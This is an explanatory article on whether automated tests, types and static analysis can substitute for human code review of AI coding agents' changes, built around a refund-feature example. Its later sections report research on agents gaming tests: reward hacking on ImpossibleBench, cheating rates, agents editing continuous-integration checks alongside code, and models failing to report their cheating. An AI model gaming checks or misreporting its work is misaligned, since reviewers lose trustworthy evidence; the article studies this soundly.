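# Whether automated tests, types and static analysis can substitute for line-by-line human code review

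## What would automated checks replace?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before it joins the team's shared code. The formal version dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM published a staged procedure for inspecting code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes how teams later settled on a lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read a small change on screen and leave comments. Automated tools can also check every change by running tests, looking for data of the wrong kind and searching for known patterns of error. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit it, run tools and propose changes with little human direction, now write code faster than people can read it. This raises the question of whether a person still needs to read every line when the automated checks pass.

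### How a change reaches the shared code

Programmers keep a program's source in a repository, which records every version. A proposed change appears as a diff, the set of lines it adds, removes or alters. The author submits the diff in a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. On GitHub, where many teams host their repositories, a pull request's page has separate tabs for discussion, the diff, and the results of tests and builds, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. Those results come from continuous integration, the service that builds the code and runs the automated checks on every proposed change.

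A gate is any check or approval that must succeed before a change can merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists gates that administrators can choose, including a minimum number of approving reviews, approval from the code's designated owner, and a set of checks that must succeed. However, a required check with the status "skipped" does not block a merge, and by default administrators can bypass the rules.

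Suppose the developers of an online shop want to let customers request refunds on the website, and one of them gives the job to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. The agent works in its own temporary environment. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can research the repository, draft a plan, edit the code on a branch (a separate version that leaves the shared code untouched), and run the tests, all in a session of at most 59 minutes. It then opens a pull request.

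By default, continuous-integration jobs do not start when Copilot submits code. The jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets, so someone must first look over the change and press a button to run them. If the repository requires approvals, the developer who asked for the work cannot supply one. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* requires another reviewer to approve. Once the checks and approvals are in, the pull request can merge. Busy repositories add a merge queue, which reruns the required checks on the change combined with those ahead of it.

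Administrators can switch off much of this human involvement. They can let the jobs run without anyone's consent and let a pull request merge automatically when it meets every requirement. Since 1 September 2026, they can also let GitHub's AI reviewer submit an approval that counts toward the required number. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) describes this feature as a public preview that is off by default and that administrators can limit to chosen files. With these settings on, a change can reach the shared code without a second person reading any of it.

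The pressure to use such settings comes from volume. Review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Code Review*). At the end of October 2026, 21% of the public pull requests in the sample behind Amplifying's *Agent Trends* carried an agent's mark. The broadest data come from two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who studied work records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms (described in Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). At firms using coding agents, code volume rose by up to 30% while review time rose by 49% (summarised in Cross, 2026, *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*). In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck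 in delivery, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code the same agents wrote (reported in Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI review paid for that survey, so its framing deserves some caution. Adding an AI reviewer does not clearly relieve the pressure either. A survey of 2,590 people at one large software company found no link between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up (Murphy-Hill, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

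### What machines check and what people check

A test runs part of a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Whatever decides whether the result is correct is called the test oracle. A type is a label on a piece of data, such as "date" or "whole number", that limits what the program may do with it. A type checker scans the code and reports places where the program uses data in a way its type doesn't allow.

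Static analysis examines code for faults without running it, for instance by matching known bad patterns or tracing where data can travel. When it looks for security vulnerabilities, it is called static application security testing, or SAST. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. It can comment on anything in the text, including the choice of names, but its verdict is a judgement rather than the result of a fixed rule.

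The practice in dispute is line-by-line review, in which a person other than the author reads every changed line before the merge. In its public guide, Google asks reviewers to look at every line they have been assigned and at least be sure they understand what all the code is doing. They may sometimes skim data files and generated code, but not a "human-written class, function, or block of code". The exemption for generated code is presumably meant for files that a tool produces by fixed rules. An agent's code fits neither category well, since a machine generated it but no fixed procedure guarantees what is in it.

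Instead of reading every line, people can approve the plan before the agent writes anything, read only the changes that touch risky parts of the system, or try out the finished feature. At Google, a colleague has to confirm that a change is correct and comprehensible, but the owner of that part of the codebase may give a separate approval without dwelling on each line. The owner considers whether the change belongs there and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. DX, a company that studies developer productivity, reports that Meta uses an automated system to review a selected set of changes and sends higher-risk ones to people.

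*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform operator who did no line-by-line code review. She had no formal training in software engineering, and coding agents wrote the software for her. She approved or revised each plan, had a separate agent review the code, and tried the result in staging, a private copy of the system, before releasing it. This worked well for behaviour she could see on a screen but badly for what she could not see. Several monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had happened without checking that a usable backup existed, and an audit stopped running without producing any failure. She did keep control over what went live, but with one operator, one platform and no comparison group, the case can't show whether her methods let through more defects than reading the code would have.

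### What would count as a substitute

If a change passes its automated checks, can a team merge it without line-by-line review and lose nothing the review would have provided? The answer depends on what a substitute has to do, and there are three possible requirements.

To replace a human reviewer, automated checks might have to find every fault that the reviewer would find in a change. For a team that already runs the checks, the faults that matter are the ones a reviewer would find and the checks would miss.

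A weaker standard requires the checks to catch only as many faults as a reader would, so *C* need only be as large as *H*, either by count or with each fault weighted by the damage it would do. Suppose a body of code has 100 faults, of which a reader would find 30 and the checks find 40, with 10 found by both. The checks meet this standard by count, but a team that drops the reader misses 20 faults that the reader would have caught, while a team that keeps both finds 60. Whether those 20 faults justify the hours of reading depends on what they are and on what else the reader could do with the time.

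Or the substitute might have to serve every purpose of review, including those that have little to do with faults. Google lists six benefits of review: it checks correctness, ensures that other engineers can understand the code, keeps the codebase consistent, encourages shared ownership, spreads knowledge and leaves a historical record. Google considers keeping code understandable as the codebase grows more important than checking correctness. Checks could find every fault in *H* and still leave a team in which nobody knows how the refund code works. A study that counts bugs therefore cannot show whether checks can replace review in this sense.

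Murphy-Hill describes the public debate as being between two imagined futures, one where people stay firmly in the review process and one where agents merge changes without human involvement. In Murphy-Hill's view, both are so far based on folk wisdom.

People who would give up mandatory reading argue that there is too much code to read, and they also question what reading was good for. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, still reads code but finds there is too much for anyone to read it all, so more of the checking has to move into tests and fixed constraints around the agent. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that teams may have been using review to solve the wrong problems. Monperrus goes further, arguing that agents can now meet every stated goal of review, which would leave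 people with the high-stakes decisions. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, describes the most extreme version, a "software factory" where no one writes or reviews the code.

Defenders of human review argue that automated checks can only verify code against what somebody thought to specify. Checks can't validate the specification itself, which means judging whether it is what users need. Real Python, a tutorial site, calls automated checks necessary but never sufficient, since an agent can misread a request and still write code that looks fine. GitHub advises reviewers to run the tests and static analysis first and then ask whether the code solves the right problem and suits the project's design. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that verifying code instead of reviewing it is hard in practice because nobody has settled how much testing,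 or what kind, would count as thorough.

### The refund example

The online shop illustrates these disagreements. Its developers asked the agent to let customers request a refund on the website up to and including the 30th day after delivery. The agent's pull request has sensible names and a clear description, and at a glance it looks ready to merge. This part of the example is realistic, as GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns readers that they have probably approved an agent's change without realising it, because the tests passed and the code was clean. The six faults below are made up for illustration.

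1. When the code records a refund in the shop's accounts, it passes the customer's number where the order's number belongs. Both are whole numbers, so the refund may end up against some unrelated order.
2. The code refuses a refund on the last permitted day. It requires that fewer than 30 days have passed since delivery (`days < 30`), although the task allowed the 30th day too (`days <= 30`).
3. Customers can search their past refunds by typing a word, and the code pastes whatever they type straight into a database query. Someone who types a piece of query language instead of a word can make the database reveal or alter other records.
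4. Nothing checks that the person requesting a refund owns the order. Any customer with an account can enter a stranger's order number and set off a refund on it.
5. The shop already has a routine for paying money back to a card. The agent wrote another one, and developers will have to make any later correction in both places.
6. The refund window is 30 days, but the business meant 14. Whoever wrote the task put down the wrong figure, and the agent followed it.

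The three faults are of different kinds. One missing character causes the refusal on the last day, nobody wrote the ownership check, and the 30-day window was wrong before the agent started work.

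## What do human reviewers find when they read code?

Fagan's inspections took place in long meetings, where a group went through the code line by line looking for defects. They were effective but slow. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, cite an estimate that scheduling wasted 20% of the time an inspection took. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, report that several later studies showed the meeting itself did not help reviewers find more defects. Many teams dropped the meeting when they moved to on-screen review. Over 40,000 developers had used CodeFlow, Microsoft's on-screen review tool, by the time Bacchelli and Bird studied it.

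### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft, and 44% of each group gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. When the researchers then sorted 570 review comments by subject, only 78 (14%) were about defects. The largest group, at 29%, suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, such as making the code easier to read or removing unused parts. The second-largest group was questions and answers about what the change did and why.

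Sixty-five of the defect comments concerned logic, and most of those pointed out simple slips such as an overlooked corner case. The refund code that refuses refunds on the 30th day has this kind of mistake. Only five comments concerned security. The sample is slightly skewed because Bacchelli and Bird used only threads with at least two comments, which leaves out any remark that the programmer acted on without replying.

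Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, had already found a similar pattern. One of them observed nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software, and they also collected the results of 23 student reviews. They counted any quality flaw the reviewers agreed on as a defect, which gave 388 findings from the company and 371 from the students. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students' were "evolvability" defects, which make code harder to understand or change but don't affect what it does when it runs. The second card-refund routine that the agent wrote for the online shop would be an example.

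Developers had tested their code before these reviews, so they had presumably already fixed some of the functional faults. That makes the result more relevant to a team with automated checks, which also wants to know what reading adds after testing.

Beller and colleagues studied code changes instead of review comments. They compared the code submitted for review with the version reviewers accepted in two open-source projects, and classified more than 1,400 changes. Between 69% and 81% of the changes in each sample dealt with maintainability. The agreement with the earlier study suggests that the split of roughly three to one is not just a result of how people write comments. However, the two projects are unusual because they were the only ones that reviewed every change, out of more than 30 the researchers examined that claimed to do so.

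Finding maintainability problems is useful because they can slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing, in which adding features to the worse-structured one took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. Automated tools could do some of this reviewing. The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* describes a study of seven open-source projects in which automatic methods could accurately detect 38% of the defects that reviewers had identified. Mehrpour and LaToza found that static analysis tools might catch more of what reviewers catch if teams could easily write rules for their own projects. They suggest that other defects might need tools that simulate human judgement.

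### Does review find bugs at all?

Some people conclude from figures like these that review is a poor way to look for bugs. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported that about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. They also stressed how much time review takes. Developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and the median change waited about 24 hours for its approvals. They wanted teams to apply review more precisely and did not propose abolishing it.

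Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply to that paper, objects that a share of comments is not a detection rate. If reviews averaged four comments each, 15% would still mean six comments about possible defects in every ten reviews. The percentage would also rise if reviewers stopped commenting on names and layout, even if they found no more bugs.

Counting comments also ignores how serious each fault is. A comment that the refund code never checks who owns an order counts the same as one about a wrong figure in an error message. The count also leaves out faults that authors fix before review because they know a colleague will look. One manager told Bacchelli and Bird that having to explain code to peers "drives a higher standard of coding".

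This deterrent effect is hard to measure. In a related finding, Beller and colleagues reported that between 10% and 22% of the changes authors made during review weren't a response to any review comment. In one of the two projects, developers explained that almost all of these were the author's own idea. Such changes appeared only where the reviewer had also asked for something, so a comment on one problem may lead authors to reread the rest of their work. It's unclear how much of this applies to coding agents. The person who submits an agent's code may still check it more carefully if a colleague is going to read it, but only if the submitter reads it at all.

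Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, cite research showing that parts of a program with a high proportion of reviewed changes tend to need fewer fixes after release. This is only a correlation, and teams that review more may also test more, but it is more relevant to the question than a count of comments.

### How many faults do readers find?

To work out a detection rate, researchers need code whose faults they already know. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used four small programs containing 34 faults. Some were mistakes the original programmers had made, and the researchers planted others. The participants were 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and 42 advanced students. Each of them worked on three programs, using a different technique for each:

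- **Code reading.** The reader works out what each small piece of the program does, combines these into a description of the whole, and compares it with the specification.
- **Functional testing.** The tester chooses inputs from the specification, runs the program and checks the results, without using the source code to design the tests.
- **Structural testing.** The tester looks at the source code and writes tests until every statement has run at least once.

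The professionals found more faults by reading than by functional or structural testing, and found them faster. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* gives the difference as about 80% more faults per hour. The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing performed equally well, and both did better than structural testing. In the other group, the three methods did not differ.

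Reading also found more interface faults, which occur where one part of a program connects with another, while functional testing found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong path. In the refund code, passing the customer's number where the order's number belongs looks like an interface fault, and `days < 30` looks like a control fault. If the same pattern held there, a team that gave up either method would be more likely to miss one of these faults.

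Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, says that the professionals who read the code correctly thought they had found about half the faults, while the functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a higher estimate, that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, but warn that researchers define "defect" in very different ways.

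Half is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary pull request. The programs that the professionals read were only 145 to 365 lines long, and the readers had a written specification and training in a reading technique. In earlier experiments, in which people read without a set technique, reading and testing performed about equally. On the other hand, the code had no comments, which probably made it harder to read. The experiment also excluded faults in the specification itself, so it doesn't show whether a reader would question a 30-day refund window that should have been 14 days.

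The result did not carry over easily to real projects either. When NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made reading part of its normal process, the number of defects hardly fell. Basili suspected that people were reading less carefully because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. A further experiment supported this, as developers who could not test their code afterwards read it better than those who could. A reviewer who sees that all the automated checks have passed may well read less carefully too. If so, reviewers miss some defects today because the checks exist, and comparing reviewers with checks they already rely on would understate what the reviewers could find alone.

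The laboratory later tried an approach called Cleanroom, in which developers read their code and leave the testing to someone else. In its first such project, of about 40,000 lines, two developers read all the code, but only 26% of the faults were found by both. Basili had expected more overlap, and took this as a sign that the readers weren't applying the technique properly. It also means that the faults a review catches depend a good deal on who does the reading.

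### Size, speed and familiarity

Reviewers do worse when they have too much to read. Entropic Thoughts, drawing on the 2010 book *Making Software*, says that a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing in a day, as long as they read fewer than about 50 lines per ten minutes, or 300 lines an hour. *What Is Code Review For?*, an essay which argues that review is not for catching bugs, mentions a limit of about 400 lines before concentration fails. Both figures are second-hand and best treated as rules of thumb, but at 300 lines an hour, a 1,500-line change would take five hours, most of them after the productive first hour.

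Czerwonka and colleagues measured the effect of a change's size differently, by asking whether code authors found the review comments useful. The share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files, but the drop was noticeable only from about 20 files.

Familiarity with the code had a larger effect. Authors judged only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the codebase. By the third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%. This fits what developers told Bacchelli and Bird, who concluded that understanding a change is the main difficulty in reviewing it. In their survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback. Respondents described this feedback as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. Reviewers without that knowledge tend to look for what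 is easy to see. One senior developer had watched colleagues comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same change.

In the online shop, someone new to the code could notice the unsafe database query, because it looks wrong wherever it appears. To spot the duplicate payment routine, they would need to know that the shop already had one.

### Who reads agents' pull requests?

These detection rates apply only when a person reads the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked how often people leave any sign of having read it. They used AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests, and included only repositories with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). The last two columns below compare agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories.

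| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a recorded review | 39% | 71% | 65% |
| Of those, AI reviews only | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| Of those, human reviews only | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Of those, both | 31% | 34% | 22% |
| Any recorded human review, as a share of all | 16% | 30% | 31% |

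In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing about as many of the agents' pull requests as of other people's, but they were much less likely to be the only reviewers on the agents'. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's.

The records may understate how much people read, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even though someone may have read it and approved it silently. The records may also overstate reading, because a comment that just says "looks good to me" counts as human review. The choice of repositories also matters, as the first two columns show. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about review effort,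 depending on which agents and repositories they included. The 71% figure is therefore not a general rate at which agents' changes get reviewed, and it is an even worse measure of how often people read them.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with a colleague's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Asked what most often convinces them to approve a colleague's change, 41% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 29% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 24% chose tests and 55% chose their own reasoning. If part of a change remained uncertain, 44% would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a colleague's. They also said they would give higher priority to running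 the code themselves when it was AI-written.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when continuous integration had passed. The gap was widest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, with 146 respondents less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 more willing. The paper treats these differences as upper bounds, partly because the question about AI-written changes specifically mentioned an explanation from a human.

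It is less clear that people act on this suspicion. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, labelling revisions as coming from a person or from an AI had no detectable effect on whether 385 developers accepted them. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 447 engineers at Microsoft, nearly all of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. Saying that the code's author had used AI did not change the ratings, but saying that the author was a principal engineer instead of a junior one raised them. Some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers required at least one comment.

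In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Readability can also mislead reviewers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), readability was the most prominent reason people gave both for accepting changes and for rejecting them. A complicated but neatly written change from an agent could therefore be especially easy to approve by mistake. Of the 158 people who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% complained of code that looked right but wasn't.

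## What do tests catch, and does it matter who wrote them?

In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers were less likely to name tests as what convinces them when an AI had written the change. That caution makes sense if the agent wrote the tests too, because a test can only compare the code with its writer's idea of what the code should do. One advantage of tests over reading is that they run the code, so tidy names and a clear description don't affect the result.

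### What each kind of test can detect

A unit test runs one small piece of code on its own, such as the function that decides whether an order is still inside the refund window. It can show that the function gives a wrong answer for a particular input. To isolate the piece, programmers often replace everything around it with simple stand-ins, which makes unit tests weak at finding faults in how pieces work together. In the online shop, if the stand-in for the accounts accepted any whole number, the test would miss the mixed-up customer and order numbers.

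An integration test runs the real parts together. It could catch a mix-up between order and customer numbers by issuing a refund, looking up that order in the accounts and finding no refund recorded against it. But if the test refunds order 1 for customer 1, the two numbers are the same and the mix-up goes unnoticed.

An end-to-end test uses the whole system as a user would, such as by logging in to the website and requesting a refund. It can detect a fault in any part, but it runs slowly, and a failure reveals little about where the fault is. A test that logs in as one customer and requests a refund on another customer's order would expose the missing ownership check. But somebody has to think of that test, and an author who didn't consider this case when writing the code may well overlook it again when writing the tests.

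With property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, such as "only the customer who placed an order can get a refund on it", and a tool tries many inputs in search of a counterexample. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes and other obvious failures. A fuzzer that types stray punctuation into the refund search could trigger a database error and reveal the unsafe query. It would not detect a refund refused a day too early, because nothing crashes. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* that a crash is a failure whatever the specification, but whether anything else is a failure depends on the expected behaviour, which is often vague or unstated.

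Machine-generated inputs can also miss the refused 30th day. A tool that picked 100 delivery dates at random from the past year would have only about a 24% chance of including the one that would expose the error.

Some of the refund code's faults escape all these methods. The second card-refund routine works, so it won't make any behavioural test fail. A test based on the written task would pass with the 30-day window, although the business meant 14 days.

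### Coverage and mutation testing

Teams often judge a set of tests by its coverage. Line coverage is the share of the code's lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of the code's decisions that the tests trigger, so fully covering a simple yes-or-no condition requires testing both answers.

Suppose the shop's code has the correct rule, `days <= 30`. One test checks that the code accepts a refund request on day 5, and another checks that it refuses one on day 40. Together they run both outcomes, which gives full line and branch coverage of the rule. If someone changes `<=` to `<`, both tests still pass, although the shop now refuses refunds on day 30. A test at day 30 would catch the mistake, but it wouldn't increase the coverage figure.

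Mutation testing measures this kind of gap. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate alteration, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected that mutant. The mutation score is the number of mutants detected divided by the number that behave differently from the original program. These are four possible mutants of the refund rule:

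| Rule | Day 5 | Day 30 | Day 40 | Do tests at days 5 and 40 detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `days <= 30` (original) | accepts | accepts | refuses | |
| `days < 30` | accepts | refuses | refuses | No |
| `days > 30` | refuses | refuses | accepts | Yes |
| `days == 30` | refuses | accepts | refuses | Yes |
| `days < 31` | accepts | accepts | refuses | No test can |

The last mutant does not count, because it behaves like the original when days are whole numbers. The two tests detect two of the other three mutants, a score of 67%, despite covering every branch. Adding the test at day 30 raises the score to 100%.

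No tool can always tell whether a mutant of a real program is equivalent to the original, so some undetected mutants may be harmless. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) recommends excluding both equivalent and duplicate mutants, since neither helps to find weaknesses in the tests. It also warns that a high score does not show that the mutants were any good. Tests can score well by detecting crude changes that don't resemble real bugs.

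The best-known evidence against relying on coverage comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They built 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and used mutants as stand-ins for bugs. Among sets with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the share of mutants detected. In a 2020 reply, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, argued against holding the number of tests fixed, because doing so produces unrealistic sets of tests. The dispute is about how strongly coverage predicts detection. Coverage still doesn't guarantee detection, as the refund rule shows. Low coverage is informative, though, because tests can't detect a fault in code they never run.

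Another reason not to select tests by coverage alone is that doing so can discard tests that find bugs. Becker and colleagues report that about half the tests that find simulated bugs at Meta do not raise coverage.

Google has used mutation testing for years and shows undetected mutants to developers during code review. *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google. Developers who used the method wrote more tests, and fewer mutants went undetected over time. The researchers also found that, for many serious bugs Google had already fixed, mutation testing would have pointed to a related gap in the tests when the bug was introduced.

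Meta uses language models to create mutants that target a particular concern, instead of altering code at random. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports using the system on 10,795 classes (units of program code), with a focus on privacy. The system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 new tests. In trials at Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests offered to them but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Acceptance shows that engineers found the tests worth keeping, which is weaker evidence than a count of real bugs caught.

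### When the agent writes the tests

Suppose the agent in the online shop knew that the 30th day should count but typed the wrong symbol. If it wrote a test for day 30, the test would fail and the agent could correct the mistake. But suppose it had misread the task and thought the 30th day was too late. It would write a test that expects a refusal on day 30, and the test would pass. Coverage and the mutation score would both be 100%. The test would also make the fault harder to fix, because it would fail when someone corrected the rule.

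An author's own tests can catch slips but rarely catch the author's misunderstandings of the task. This applies to people as much as to agents, and is one reason to have someone else test or read the code. If an agent writes both the code and the tests and nobody reads either, the agent's interpretation of the task is never compared with anyone else's.

Agents write a lot of tests. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,582 pull requests involving agents with 3,122 from people. Tests appeared in 43% of the agents' pull requests and 40% of people's. Where tests were present, they made up 40% of the changed lines in the agents' pull requests and 23% in people's. The study found no meaningful difference overall in "test smells", which are signs of poorly constructed tests, such as many unexplained checks in one test. However, a test without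 smells can still expect the wrong answer.

People and agents differed more in how often they changed existing tests. In a hand-checked sample of pull requests that included tests, 44% of those written by people changed existing tests alongside the code, compared with 21% of those written by agents. Agents more often added new tests. It's hard to say which is better. An old test that the agent leaves alone still reflects somebody else's understanding of the program, so it is a useful independent check. But some old tests need to change when the program's intended behaviour changes, and adding new tests instead makes the test suite harder to maintain.

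Measuring whether tests suit a change is harder than checking whether they exist. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure this using 1,454 pairs of pull requests, each with one by an agent and one by a person from the same repository. They expected agents' changes to lack matching evidence more often, such as an integration test for a change to how components connect. They used a language model to assess three kinds of evidence and a fixed rule to check whether a unit test accompanied changed logic.

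Contrary to what Dautovi and Wu expected, agents came out ahead on all four measures, although the difference for integration tests was not statistically significant on the main measure. By the fixed rule, 58% of agents' pull requests had a matching unit test, against 52% of people's. This small lead was no longer distinguishable from zero once Dautovi and Wu adjusted for the pull request's size and whether it linked to a description of the problem. The leads based on the language model's judgments shrank but remained. Agents link to such descriptions more often than people do, and the model could read them, while the rule used only files. Dautovi and Wu conclude that a language model's verdict partly reflects how a pull request is presented.

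The study acknowledges that its measurements are weak. It had required the system to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time, but actual agreement was between 4% and 60%. The two human raters also barely agreed with each other. The fixed rule can also credit an existing test because of its filename, without establishing that the test runs the changed code. The study therefore doesn't show that agents verify their work better than people do, but it does give reviewers reason to be careful with a pull request that looks thoroughly tested.

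Checks can also lose their independence when an agent edits the instructions that tell continuous integration which checks to run. An agent sometimes has a good reason to do this, for instance when a feature needs a new program installed before the tests can start. But if the same pull request changes both the code and the process that checks it, passing may be only weak evidence that the code works. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call this a circular verification failure.

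A study of 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025 found that about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both the application and the files used to build, test or deploy it, most often the continuous-integration files. In matched samples from two datasets, 43% and 56% of these merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, typically in about half an hour. The comparable figure for people, available in only one dataset, was 19%. That comparison rests on roughly 80 pull requests on each side, and someone may have read a change without leaving a comment or review. Most of the edits were probably legitimate. Still, leaving changes to the checks unread is risky, because a mistake there can weaken the evidence for every later change.

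### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also make tests pass without solving the problem. AI researchers call this reward hacking, since models learn partly from rewards for passing tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured it by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by disobeying.

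GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the tasks based on real software repositories when the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On small self-contained problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. These conflicts were artificial, but tests and tasks also conflict in ordinary work. If the shop shortened its refund window to 14 days, an old test might still expect it to accept a refund on day 20. An agent that put the tests first would leave the old rule in place.

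Later models still cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20% and 37.5%, respectively. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the results hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model can handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

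Rates look far lower when only successful cheating is counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers attempts during training to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In a large group of coding exercises, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward this way about 0.06% of the time, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. But in the exercises it shared with recent models, an automated judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is bad often depends on the context. The gap between attempts and successes suggests that protecting tests well matters a great deal, and a typical company's tests may be less well protected than a laboratory's training exercises.

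All these figures depend on what the researchers can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants solutions or held-out tests within an agent's reach and records whether the agent opens them. Each recorded case is certain, but the benchmark doesn't detect other shortcuts, so its rates are lower bounds. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable. In experiments by the British government's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently report their attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The tasks were in cybersecurity, so the figure may differ for ordinary programming.

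An agent can also pass the tests without obviously cheating, by building only what they check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering and grouping separately, while a hidden test used both in a single query. The specification required the combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets.

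The leading agents all passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and this gap grew with the size of the program. For the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with under 10,000 lines in the reference solution. On tasks with over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none closed the gap, and giving the agents more attempts did not reliably narrow it.

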